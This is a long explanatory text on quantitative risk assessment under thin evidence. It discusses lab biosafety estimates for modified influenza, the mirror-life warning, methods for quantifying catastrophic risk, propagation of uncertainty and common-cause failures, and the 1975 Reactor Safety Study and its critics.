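The largest gap concerned human error, which Gryphon found to be the main source of risk. Most accidents start with a slip of the hand, and people fail more often than equipment does. In one set of scenarios, Gryphon estimated that the chance of a worker responding wrongly to an exhaust fan's failure alarm was about 30 times the chance of the fan failing. Earlier assessments had either left out human error or, like the 2012 assessment of a federal animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, used one rate for every kind of mistake. Ritterson and Casagrande found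 only one source of error measurements from biological laboratories, which covered animal bites.

They also lacked a usable history of accidents. The United States had no complete or standardized record of incidents and near misses in high-containment laboratories, and nobody knew how many such laboratories there were. Ritterson and Casagrande contrast this with aviation. In 1974 a United Airlines flight narrowly avoided an accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry, and a few weeks later a TWA airliner crashed near Washington from the same cause, killing 92 people. The government then set up a no-fault system for reporting even minor mistakes.

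### Borrowing error rates from aircraft and reactors

Gryphon took most of its human error rates from aerospace and nuclear power, where specialists have measured mistakes for decades. This was reasonable because many errors have little to do with the particular hazard. Gryphon argued, for example, that a worker will overfill a tube equally often whatever pathogen is in it.

That argument is stronger for applying one laboratory's figure to another than for applying a control room's figure to a laboratory. A reactor operator reads instruments and follows procedures, while a virologist handles small tubes and frightened animals, often in protective equipment. Gavin Huntley-Fenner, a human-factors specialist, told the National Academies symposium that working in such equipment and fatigue both make people less reliable. But people may also take more care with a virus that could kill them. The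 borrowed rates could therefore have been too high or too low. When assessors know the direction of a surrogate's error, they can at least use it as a bounding estimate, but that was not possible here.

### What the relative estimate left out

A relative estimate avoids some of this trouble because an unknown that affects both sides of a comparison cancels out. Write the risk of working with an ordinary virus as *a* × *e* × *d*, where *a* is the rate of accidental infections, *e* the chance that an infection leads to an outbreak beyond local control, and *d* the deaths that follow. If the same people do the same work with a modified virus, *a* stays the same, and the ratio of the two risks is

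(*a* × *e*′ × *d*′) / (*a* × *e* × *d*) = (*e*′ / *e*) × (*d*′ / *d*).

Casagrande gives the example of a seasonal influenza virus altered so that people's existing immunity no longer recognises it. The change multiplies the chance of escape by two or three and the number of deaths by ten, so the risk is 20 to 30 times as high, whatever the accident rate.

The borrowed error rates cancel less completely when the laboratories being compared have different working conditions. Gryphon estimated that an infection was only 0.03 times as likely in a SARS laboratory as in one working on seasonal influenza, with a range from 0.02 to 0.04. The SARS laboratory has stricter containment, at biosafety level 3 out of 4 rather than level 2. Part of the difference in risk comes from extra respiratory protection, and how much that helps depends on how often people wear it incorrectly. The estimate therefore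 still relies on the borrowed error rates, and its range looks narrow given that reliance.

A multiple also means little without a baseline. Casagrande asked whether a hundredfold increase from a low level would be reason enough to refuse funding, and pointed out that nobody had agreed how much risk from work on natural viruses was acceptable. The baseline itself changed during the project. Gryphon's draft used the 1918 pandemic influenza virus as the worst natural strain. Gryphon then accounted for the protection that many people now have against that virus from exposure to a related one in 2009. The 1957 pandemic virus became the worst instead, with over a hundred times as many expected cases, though it was only a tenth as deadly. Making a virus more transmissible added much less to the relative risk against the new baseline, even though the modified viruses were the same.

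### Klotz's critique and the absolute estimates

Gryphon Scientific knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, mostly working on seasonal influenza. To illustrate the absolute risk, its draft report assumed that three infections had gone unnoticed, which would mean a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, responded to the draft in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015). Klotz thought Gryphon could have done better and called the figure of three a guess, probably a low one, because a researcher with mild influenza may never see a doctor, and one who does will probably assume the infection was picked up outside work.

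The rule of three also gives an upper limit of three infections for 2,000 laboratory-years with none recorded. Gryphon's assumption was therefore cautious if someone would have noticed every infection, which Klotz had good reason to doubt. Klotz also objected to expressing the result as the number of years between pandemics, because a long gap sounds safe even when the next pandemic could kill millions of people.

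For the sake of argument, Klotz then used Gryphon's own figures to estimate the absolute risk from an avian influenza virus adapted to spread through the air between mammals:

1. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.0015 per laboratory-year.
2. The stricter containment of a SARS laboratory multiplies this by 0.03, giving 0.000045.
3. Gryphon put the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic at about 0.4 per cent, giving 0.00000018.
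4. Klotz assumed that a pandemic would kill about 90 million people, so the expected toll is about 16 deaths per laboratory-year.

Others had already made absolute estimates from other data. At the symposium, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch used infection rates from American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had made one of the modified viruses, disputed the result and said, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Lipsitch invited anyone with better figures to provide them, and Fouchier's calculations gave a far lower risk. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, later dropped Gryphon's figures and used official accident reports and published models of how outbreaks spread.

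| Estimate | Infections or releases per laboratory-year | Chance that one starts a pandemic | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's figures | 0.0045% | 0.4% | 16 |
| Lipsitch, at the National Academies symposium | 0.2% | About 5–50% | 2,000 to 1.4 million |
| Klotz, with accident reports | About 0.2% | 15% | Not given |

Klotz's two estimates of the chance of a pandemic differ about 1,700-fold. The release rate accounts for a factor of about 45, and the chance that a release starts a pandemic accounts for nearly 40. Better data on human error would have helped resolve the difference in release rate, but not the other difference, which is about how an outbreak begins. Klotz thought Gryphon had added a needless step by requiring a local outbreak first, because a single infected researcher could start a pandemic directly.

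Gryphon was understandably reluctant to choose a number when estimates were this far apart, but Fouchier's alternative also has a drawback. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, argue that explicit estimates are better than implicit ones, even when they are very uncertain, because people can see where they disagree. A funder who approves an experiment without a numerical estimate has still judged the risk to be small enough. Farquhar and colleagues suggest requiring laboratories to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer has to put a price on the risk. They admit that a global pandemic would be too expensive even for the companies that insure insurers.

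Gryphon might have done best to publish the full range of estimates, with the assumption behind each end. Ritterson and Casagrande themselves regret the lack of absolute figures, which left open what baseline risk is acceptable and distracted people from the policy.

### Were the data really missing?

Klotz's later article objects on different grounds, that much of the evidence already existed. American laboratories must report accidents with the most dangerous pathogens to a federal programme, which received 749 reports from 2009 to 2015. Klotz attributed 79 per cent of them to human error. In another 128 reports to NIH, obtained through a freedom of information request, the share was 67 per cent. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a similar share, 69 per cent of 309 incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021.

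These reports establish less than Klotz suggests. They show what share of reported accidents involved human error, but an event tree requires the number of errors per thousand attempts. Nobody counted the attempts, so the error rate was a true gap. However, the reports and the number of laboratories can be used to estimate a rough rate of infections per laboratory-year without data on individual errors. Gryphon could have used that estimate to check its detailed model. In the terms used earlier, this was unretrieved evidence, although Ritterson and Casagrande would reply that the records were too incomplete to yield usable statistics.

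### What researchers have measured since

Gryphon's researchers later collected some of the missing evidence themselves. In *Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations*, Kim, Wyneken and colleagues (2024) used a marker substance that shows where liquid has spilled. They slipped dummy samples containing it into the normal work of clinical laboratories in Brazil, Jordan and Tunisia, where staff did not know which samples were fake. They also asked volunteers at two American universities to fill plates that each had 96 small wells, and inspected the work area after each plate.

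Experienced volunteers made about 4 errors per 1,000 manipulations, and inexperienced ones about 8. If filling one well counts as one manipulation, an experienced worker would spill something on about one plate in three. The clinical laboratories had similar error rates, which suggests that volunteers can reasonably stand in for people at work. The volunteers noticed at most 52 per cent of their own mistakes, which also matters for accident records because people cannot report spills they did not notice.

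Related experiments have covered other small accidents. Wyneken, Cerles and colleagues (2023), in *Rate of Splashes When Opening Microfuge Tubes with Various Methods*, measured how often a common type of tube splashes when opened. Casagrande, in *Empirical Research in Biosafety*, describes work on leaking tubes, needle sticks and the droplets that a dropped plate throws into the air.

These are mostly manual slips, the easiest errors to reproduce safely. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether workers ignore an alarm or hide an exposure for fear of the consequences. Ritterson and Casagrande thought that behaviour after an accident could matter most, since a worker who reports an exposure and isolates is much less likely to infect anyone.

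The gap in accident records has closed more slowly. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) still found reporting too poor for a robust assessment of the problem. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes a new biosafety policy for the institutions it supports, with comments due by 19 October. The policy would extend coverage from research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to biohazards generally, including natural pathogens. It would also require a standard form for incidents and a report of every incident at the two highest biosafety levels. This would be a real improvement, but it would not apply to laboratories without NIH support.

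Lack of money is a weak justification for the delay. Ritterson and Casagrande asked for $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the budget of one NIH institute. Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* describes a later paper in which Casagrande asked for $10 million. By comparison, the American agencies responsible for nuclear and chemical safety together had more than $1 billion.

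### When more evidence is worth waiting for

Research takes time and money, so assessors need a way to judge whether a study is worth doing before the decision. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding now.

Suppose a project would bring a benefit of 50 units but has a 10 per cent chance of being hazardous, in which case it would also cause a loss of 1,000 units. Going ahead is worth 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −50 units on average. Not going ahead is worth 0, so without more evidence it is the better choice.

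Now suppose a perfect study could reveal whether the project is hazardous. In 90 per cent of cases it would find no hazard, and the project would go ahead and bring its benefit of 50. In the other cases the decision-makers would cancel it. The average result is 0.9 × 50 = 45, so perfect information is worth 45.

Real studies miss some hazards. A study that catches 80 per cent of hazards and never raises a false alarm would give an all-clear 92 per cent of the time, including the 2 per cent of cases in which the project is hazardous and the study misses it. Going ahead after an all-clear is worth 0.92 × 50 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 26. If the study catches only half of the hazards, going ahead is worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −2.5. The decision-makers should then refuse the project even after an all-clear, as they would have done without the study, so the study is worth nothing.

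| Share of hazards the study catches | Chance of an all-clear | Chance of hazard after an all-clear | Best choice after an all-clear | Value of the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | 5.3% | Refuse | 0 |
| 80% | 92% | 2.2% | Proceed | 26 |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | Proceed | 45 |

With these figures, going ahead makes sense only if the chance of a hazard is below 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of 1,000 equals the benefit of 50. The weaker study lowers the chance from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent, a large reduction but not quite enough to justify going ahead. A study would have to catch about 53 per cent of hazards to have any value.

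The method's obvious weakness is that somebody has to supply the starting probability of a hazard, here 10 per cent. If it were 1 per cent, going ahead would already be the best choice, and perfect information would be worth only 9.5. It helps to repeat the calculation with several starting probabilities, because evidence is worth most when the decision is close.

The calculation also shows why Gryphon's missing benchmark mattered so much. Better error rates can change a funding decision only if the funder has some idea of how much risk is too much. The government ended its pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals individually, years before Kim and colleagues published their error rates. Those rates can still help laboratories by showing them which tubes and techniques to avoid.

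### Mirror life, a warning without an example

For some questions, the most direct experiment would create the danger it was meant to assess. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They warned against making mirror bacteria, which do not exist and which they thought were probably at least a decade away. Some of the researchers had earlier hoped to build mirror cells.

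Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from one form and their DNA from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The argument for danger is that immune systems, and many of the viruses and microbes that keep bacterial numbers down in nature, recognise and destroy bacteria largely with molecules that fit only one form. A mirror bacterium could therefore escape many of these defences at once. This would be a common-cause failure, because defences that look independent all rely on the form of the molecules. If the bacterium could also find enough food, it might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody would be able to remove it from the environment.

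There are no mirror bacteria to study, so Adamala and colleagues relied on surrogates. Mirror-image proteins resist digestion and tend to provoke weak immune responses. People born without one part of the immune system can die of infections that others hardly notice. Both comparisons are imperfect, because a single protein is much simpler than a living cell, and a person with an immune deficiency faces bacteria that are well suited to living in human bodies. The surrogates make the danger plausible but cannot show how likely it is, and *Confronting risks of mirror life* gives no probability.

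The dispute over how much harm mirror bacteria could do rests on general biology, which cannot settle it. One objection is that they would starve, because much of the food around them would have the wrong form. Adamala and colleagues answer that some nutrients have no mirror form and that certain ordinary bacteria can already live on them. It is harder to say whether a mirror bacterium living on them would grow fast enough in a body or in soil to do much harm. Critics can also point out that successful pathogens usually have specialised ways of attaching to their hosts, which a mirror bacterium would lack. The reply is that bacteria without them do kill people with weakened defences.

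Adamala and colleagues nonetheless recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe. They can recommend this without estimating the probability of harm because they see little to lose by waiting. Most of the expected medical benefits would come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. In the example above, the loss was 20 times the benefit, so the project had to be at least 95 per cent likely to be safe. If the loss were a million times the benefit, the chance of a hazard would have to be below one in a million, and nobody could be that confident about an organism that no one has seen.

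This kind of reasoning could rule out almost any experiment if a tiny probability of catastrophe were enough, because anyone can imagine a large enough catastrophe. The mirror-life warning is stronger because it describes a specific mechanism and supports most of the steps with experiments on related things. Critics can therefore challenge each step, and experiments on how immune cells respond to mirror molecules could strengthen or weaken the warning without anyone making a mirror organism.

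The more practical dispute is over how much research to restrict. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fear of an organism that is still a distant prospect should not stop useful work on mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues do not want to stop that work either, but some of it would also bring a mirror cell closer. At meetings in Paris and Manchester that year, scientists discussed which research to restrict. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life among its reasons for moving its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight, and complained that there was still no international plan to deal with mirror life.

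## Expressing uncertainty and carrying it through the calculation

By this stage the assessors have numbers for most branches of the event tree, but the numbers differ in kind. One is a measured failure rate, another is an error rate borrowed from aviation, and a third is only an upper limit. The assessors have to combine them without making the result look more certain than the evidence justifies.

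### Choosing a method

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard that might end civilisation or the human species, such as asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. It considers ten methods, including a few that nobody had yet applied to such hazards, and rates each on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. The uncertainty criterion is how well it lets assessors measure their doubt and correct their biases. Accessibility is whether a small research group could use it, and utility is whether policymakers would find the result credible and useful.

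| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract arguments, such as reasoning from humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation from past events and simple "toy" models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
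| Large existing models, such as climate models, adapted to extremes | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Averages that give some experts more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

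No method is best overall, and each scores low on at least one criterion. The ratings are informal judgements, and Beard and colleagues were less sure of some than of others. They found more worrying problems in how people use the methods. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model or data. Researchers also kept repeating weak estimates when better ones existed. For example, one widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and many volcanologists think it is too pessimistic.

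A transparent method does not guarantee agreement. In the dispute over modified influenza viruses, Marc Lipsitch and a colleague used the same simple model as Ron Fouchier, yet their published results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from past events is also less informative for human extinction than for house fires. Nobody could be alive to observe a past human extinction, so its absence from the record is weaker evidence that the risk is low.

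The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) summarises a reply by the institute's director, Seth Baum. His main objection is that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event has to be to count as one. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and a 1 in 20 chance of ending civilisation if it happens. The annual chance that nuclear war ends civilisation is then 0.05 per cent. Most of the studies in the review estimate only the chance of the event, like the 1 per cent here, and leave out the chance that it would be an existential catastrophe. Beard and colleagues had warned readers about this, but the estimates still lack that second probability.

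Baum also noticed that methods with better results tend to be harder to use. The table mostly supports this, though weighted averages of expert estimates are hard to use and give mediocre results. Finally, Baum argues that some decisions don't require a number, because a precaution with no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. This is true but settles few real disputes. People argued over gain-of-function research, for example, because restricting it would mean giving something up.

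### From a worst case to a set of distributions

Assessors can express their uncertainty in more or less detail, whatever method they choose. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels, from only identifying a hazard to presenting a set of probability distributions.

| Level | What the assessors report | When it is enough | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
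| 0 | The hazard exists | The remedy is cheap or obvious | Gives no idea of the size of the risk |
| 1 | The worst case | Even the worst case would be acceptable | Somebody can usually imagine a worse one |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The bound is below the acceptable limit | Cautious assumptions pile up |
| 3 | A best estimate | Errors in either direction cost about the same | Hides unlikely disasters |
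| 4 | One probability distribution | The decision depends on how likely losses of different sizes are | Hides disagreement between models |
| 5 | A set of distributions | The evidence supports several models | Hard to read and to act on |

It makes sense to start with little detail and add more only while it could change the decision. For the ageing cabinets, a worst case might be enough. Bounds are less useful for comparing options. If assessors judge one laboratory by cautious upper bounds and an identical one by best estimates, the first will look more dangerous.

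The last two levels, a single distribution and a set of distributions, differ in how they treat competing models. Suppose two models of a laboratory accident are equally credible, and one gives a chance of 1 in 100 per year while the other gives 1 in 10,000. A single distribution averages these to about 1 in 200, which may be enough for a decision about one laboratory. But based on that average, a government that licenses a hundred laboratories of the same design would expect an accident about every two years, when the models imply either about one a year or about one a century. A set of distributions keeps those two possibilities separate. Uncertainty about which model is right is epistemic and shared by all hundred laboratories, while uncertainty about when accidents happen under either model is aleatory.

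### Judging the evidence behind a probability

Equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence, as in the urn example, and the difference matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose one assessor has seen a cabinet fail once in 100 tests, and another has seen 100 failures in 10,000. Both estimate the probability of failure at 1 per cent. If the next ten tests bring two failures, the first assessor's estimate rises to 2.7 per cent, while the second's hardly changes.

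Derbyshire and Aven therefore want every subjective probability to come with a judgement about the strength of the knowledge behind it. A very low probability is a poor reason to disregard a disaster if that knowledge is scant. In a scheme that Terje Aven developed with Roger Flage, knowledge counts as weak if at least one of these conditions holds: the assumptions are strong simplifications, reliable data are lacking, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. In the invented laboratory, the knowledge behind the manufacturer's figure for the cabinets would count as weak because reliable data are lacking.

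In its reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one set of terms for probability, such as "likely", and another for confidence, which combines the quality of the evidence with how much experts agree.

A properly wide distribution already contains the doubts that somebody thought to include. Derbyshire and Aven are more concerned with the difference between the consequences an assessment lists and those that could actually happen, where a distribution doesn't help. They also see a danger in their own side's remedy, because a box marked "knowledge" may lead people to fill it with what they know. They therefore propose a separate entry for "unknowledge", the economist G. L. S. Shackle's word for what nobody involved yet knows. It is less clear whether assessors could fill in that entry with anything more than a general warning.

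The European Food Safety Authority has a standard procedure for much of this, described by Benford and colleagues. It begins with a well-defined question, such as "How many escapes will there be in the first 20 years?" rather than "Is the laboratory safe?" The assessors list the sources of uncertainty in each part of the assessment, pick out the ones that matter most, and estimate their effects singly or in groups. They combine these estimates, allowing for links between sources, and then judge the overall uncertainty.

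The authority asks for numbers because words like "unlikely" mean different things to different people and can imply a view about whether the risk is acceptable. Its panels tried the procedure for a year, and many of their concerns were about relying on expert judgement. The authority kept the requirement but let the amount of work vary, since some requests need an answer within days. It also asks assessors who use cautious assumptions to say how much protection those assumptions give. This is useful because assumptions described as "conservative" can range from slightly cautious to extremely exaggerated.

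### Safeguards that fail together

Assessors can start with good figures for each safeguard and still get the wrong answer by combining them incorrectly. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a fire or a badly written maintenance manual. The chance that all three fail is

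0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)³ = 0.0005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 5 in 10,000. This is 500 times the first answer, although each safeguard still fails exactly 1 time in 100. Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that three safeguards all fail | The same with a fourth identical safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
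| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Adding another identical safeguard hardly helps when a common cause can make them all fail. A fourth safeguard that failed just as often as the others, but shared no cause of failure with them, would cut the last figure from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 200,000.

It is very hard to show that the fraction of failures with a common cause is small enough to ignore. Common causes contribute less than independent failures only if that fraction is below about 1 in 10,000. Suppose an operator has examined 300 failures and found no common cause. By the rule of three, the true fraction could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would make a joint failure a hundred times as likely as the independent calculation suggests. Failure records could therefore hardly establish a claim of one in a million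 for three similar safeguards, so an assessor who makes that claim is relying on an engineering argument about why the safeguards have nothing in common.

Assessors can model a known common cause with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading to it. In the invented laboratory, suppose the shared power supply is down 1 time in 1,000, which disables both the cabinet and the room. With the power on, each fails independently 9 times in 1,000. The cabinet and the room then each fail about 1 time in 100 overall, but the room fails in 11 per cent of the cases where the cabinet has failed. Assessors can also use the network to infer causes from failures. If both have failed, there is a 93 per cent chance that the power was down, so the power supply is probably what the operator needs to fix.

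Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks above fault trees for handling uncertainty, partly for this reason. But the networks need a probability for every link, and when evidence is scarce, the results depend heavily on the modeller's initial assumptions. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence altogether. They suggest modelling it with Bayesian networks and copulas, which are functions that join separate distributions into one and specify how the quantities vary together.

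### Multiplying uncertain factors

Many risk estimates are the product of several uncertain factors. Suppose there are five, and the assessors think each has a 90 per cent chance of lying between a tenth of its central value and ten times that value. Simply multiplying the five lowest values, and then the five highest, gives a range from 100,000 times below the central estimate to 100,000 times above it. Beard and colleagues warn that this range overstates the uncertainty, because five independent factors will rarely all be at the same extreme.

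A better calculation needs a shape for each factor's distribution. Risk analysts often choose the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. The calculation then has four steps:

1. In a bell curve, 90 per cent of the values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. A tenfold range therefore means a standard deviation of ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40 on the logarithmic scale.
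2. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms. For independent factors the variances add too, so the product's standard deviation is 1.40 × √5 = 3.13.
3. The 90 per cent range of the product extends by a factor of exp(1.645 × 3.13), or about 170, in either direction.
4. The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(3.13²/2) times its median, which is about 134 times.

If the median is one in a million per year, the 90 per cent range runs from about 1 in 170 million to 1 in 5,800, and the mean is about 1 in 7,500. These figures all describe the same state of knowledge. A report that gives only "one in a million" gives the most reassuring of the usual summaries, and an expected number of deaths calculated from that figure would be 134 times too low.

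About 93 per cent of the mean comes from the top 5 per cent of the distribution, where the assessors usually have the least evidence. A distribution with a shorter tail might have had the same median but a much lower mean. Anyone who bases a decision on such a mean should check whether the extreme values behind it are physically possible.

The formula works because every factor is lognormal and independent. Most event trees require adding branches as well as multiplying, and have distributions of several shapes, so assessors use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results represents the uncertainty in the answer. In the five-factor example, 10,000 repetitions would typically place the median within about 4 per cent of its true value. They would be nearly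 useless for estimating the mean, which depends on a few enormous results that the sample may miss. Even a million repetitions would leave a standard error of about 13 per cent in the estimated mean.

Running more repetitions will not correct a wrong assumption about dependence. If the same mistake affects all five inputs, they will be too low together, and the real range may approach the 100,000-fold one. Assessors who do not know how their inputs are related have some safer options. One is interval analysis, which Benford and colleagues include among their methods. It multiplies the extremes, assumes nothing about dependence, and gives a very wide range.

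Probability bounds analysis uses partial statements about probability, such as "there is at most a 5 per cent chance that this factor exceeds ten times its central value". If that statement holds for each of five factors, the chance that their product exceeds 100,000 times its central value is at most 25 per cent, however the factors are related. If the factors are independent and lognormal, that chance is about 1 in 8,500. The difference between the two figures is a fair measure of how much assuming independence can add to an assessment's apparent precision.

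### The Reactor Safety Study

The most influential calculation of this kind is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in October 1975. An official report in 1957 had given an upper bound for the consequences of a large reactor accident, but nobody then thought the probability could be estimated. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years on event trees and fault trees for two American reactors. The team put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and judged this figure uncertain by a factor of 5.

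After a long controversy, the NRC appointed a review group of past critics, past defenders and newcomers, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

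The verdict makes sense because they had found errors in both directions and could measure few of them. The study made little allowance for operators' ability to improvise, and cautious regulatory habits had influenced its choice of values. Both would make the estimate too high. It may also have missed some accident sequences, and it treated common-cause failures inadequately, which would make the estimate too low. Each unmeasured error is a reason for a wider range, even if nobody knows whether it raises or lowers the central estimate.

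#### The control rods

The worst calculation concerned control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail one time in a million million. If instead 1 per cent of single failures involved all the rods, all three would fail one time in a million. The team took the first figure as a lower bound and the second as an upper bound, then took the square root of their product, which gave one in a thousand million.

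Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and nobody had reason to think the true value lay midway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the bounds would have given about one in two million, or 500 times the study's answer. That average depends almost entirely on the upper bound, which is the beta-factor calculation with a share of 1 per cent.

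Some direct evidence also existed, but analysts used it only after the study appeared. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the whole emergency shutdown system out of action. The NRC's staff divided this one failure by 659 reactor-years of experience, allowed for monthly testing, and estimated a chance of about 6 in 100,000 that the system would be out of action when needed. This was four to five times the study's figure. One event is little to go on, but Lewis and colleagues thought this a far better analysis.

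#### Thin data and wide extrapolation

Other parts of the study had similar faults. In places the team derived a whole distribution from a few data points, and it did not always carry the resulting uncertainty through to the end of the calculation. It also extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added, even though many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump cut-off that had reduced one type of core-melt risk tenfold at one of the two original reactors.

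The range of estimates for harm to health was also too narrow. For delayed cancers, the team assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cases regardless of the existing cancer rate. If it multiplies the existing rate instead, the toll could be up to four times as high. Lewis and colleagues attributed the narrow range partly to the choice of experts, who did not represent the full range of scholarly opinion.

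They were more forgiving on some points that others had often criticized. They thought the heavy use of lognormal distributions was unlikely to have caused errors larger than a factor of two or three. They also defended borrowing human error rates from other industries, which Gryphon later had to do for laboratories. They regarded reporting medians instead of means as a problem of clarity, because a reader who knows the distribution can convert one to the other.

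That last judgement seems too generous given their main finding. If the factor of 5 marks a 90 per cent range, the mean is only 1.6 times the median, but if the factor should have been 30, the mean would be about 8.5 times the median. By understating its uncertainty, the study would also have understated the expected number of accidents.

#### The fire at Browns Ferry

Seven months before the study appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many safety systems that were supposed to be independent, because their cables ran too close together, in violation of the plant's own design rules. Operators saved the reactor by improvising. The study underrated the danger that one event could disable several safety systems at once, and it could not measure how much operators' improvisation reduced the risk.

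The study's attempt to analyse the fire also shows how analysts can use a probability model in place of knowledge of the mechanism. The last four pressure-relief valves stopped working after about five and a half hours because the shared tank that supplied their compressed air had run out. Rasmussen's team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63 per cent chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter and the danger greater. Lewis and colleagues compared this to a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol. The same model would give the car about a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on its next tank.

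#### Advice for thin data

Lewis and colleagues recommended that assessors with too little data give bounds instead of a single number. The bounds should be narrow enough to be useful, and assessors can test them by varying the method of calculation. Assessors should also label each input as a measurement, a model or an opinion, and carry its uncertainty through to the end. When assessors cannot give even bounds, the trees can still show how an accident might develop. For failures with a common cause, Lewis and colleagues thought it more promising to guard against the initiating events, such as fires, floods and earthquakes, than to argue over formulas.

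This advice is more cautious than the European Food Safety Authority's, which asks assessors to express as much of their uncertainty as possible in probabilities. The two overlap, since the authority accepts bounds as a form of quantification, and Lewis and colleagues accepted subjective probabilities from people with relevant experience. For events nobody has experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, the authority would still accept a probability if the question were well defined, whereas Lewis and colleagues warned that opinion could be badly wrong. Their caution seems right for a new technology, because most of the important branches involve events without precedent.

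The reviewers also called the method sound and the study a substantial advance, although one of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience alone could establish. They valued the study's ranking of accidents more than its absolute numbers. The study had found that small leaks of cooling water, routine disturbances and human errors were important sources of risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match.

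In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the problem, and part of the core melted. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000) quotes Robert Bernero, an NRC official, who said in 1983 that risk analysis had anticipated this type of accident, but that the nuclear community had been preoccupied with using such analysis to set safety goals.

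#### What later experience shows

American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, with one core melt. At the study's central rate, 0.25 melts would be expected over that time, so the observed rate is four times as high, but still within the factor of 5. However, a single accident is consistent with rates from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year. The record also combines early plants with later ones that owners improved after Three Mile Island.

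Leaving aside smaller fuel melts at early plants, three accidents worldwide have melted the cores of five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, at the top of the study's range. The comparison is rough because the study did not cover reactors like the one at Chernobyl, and because the three melts at Fukushima had a single cause. Analyzing one reactor at a time would treat those three melts as independent accidents and make them seem far less likely to happen together than they were.

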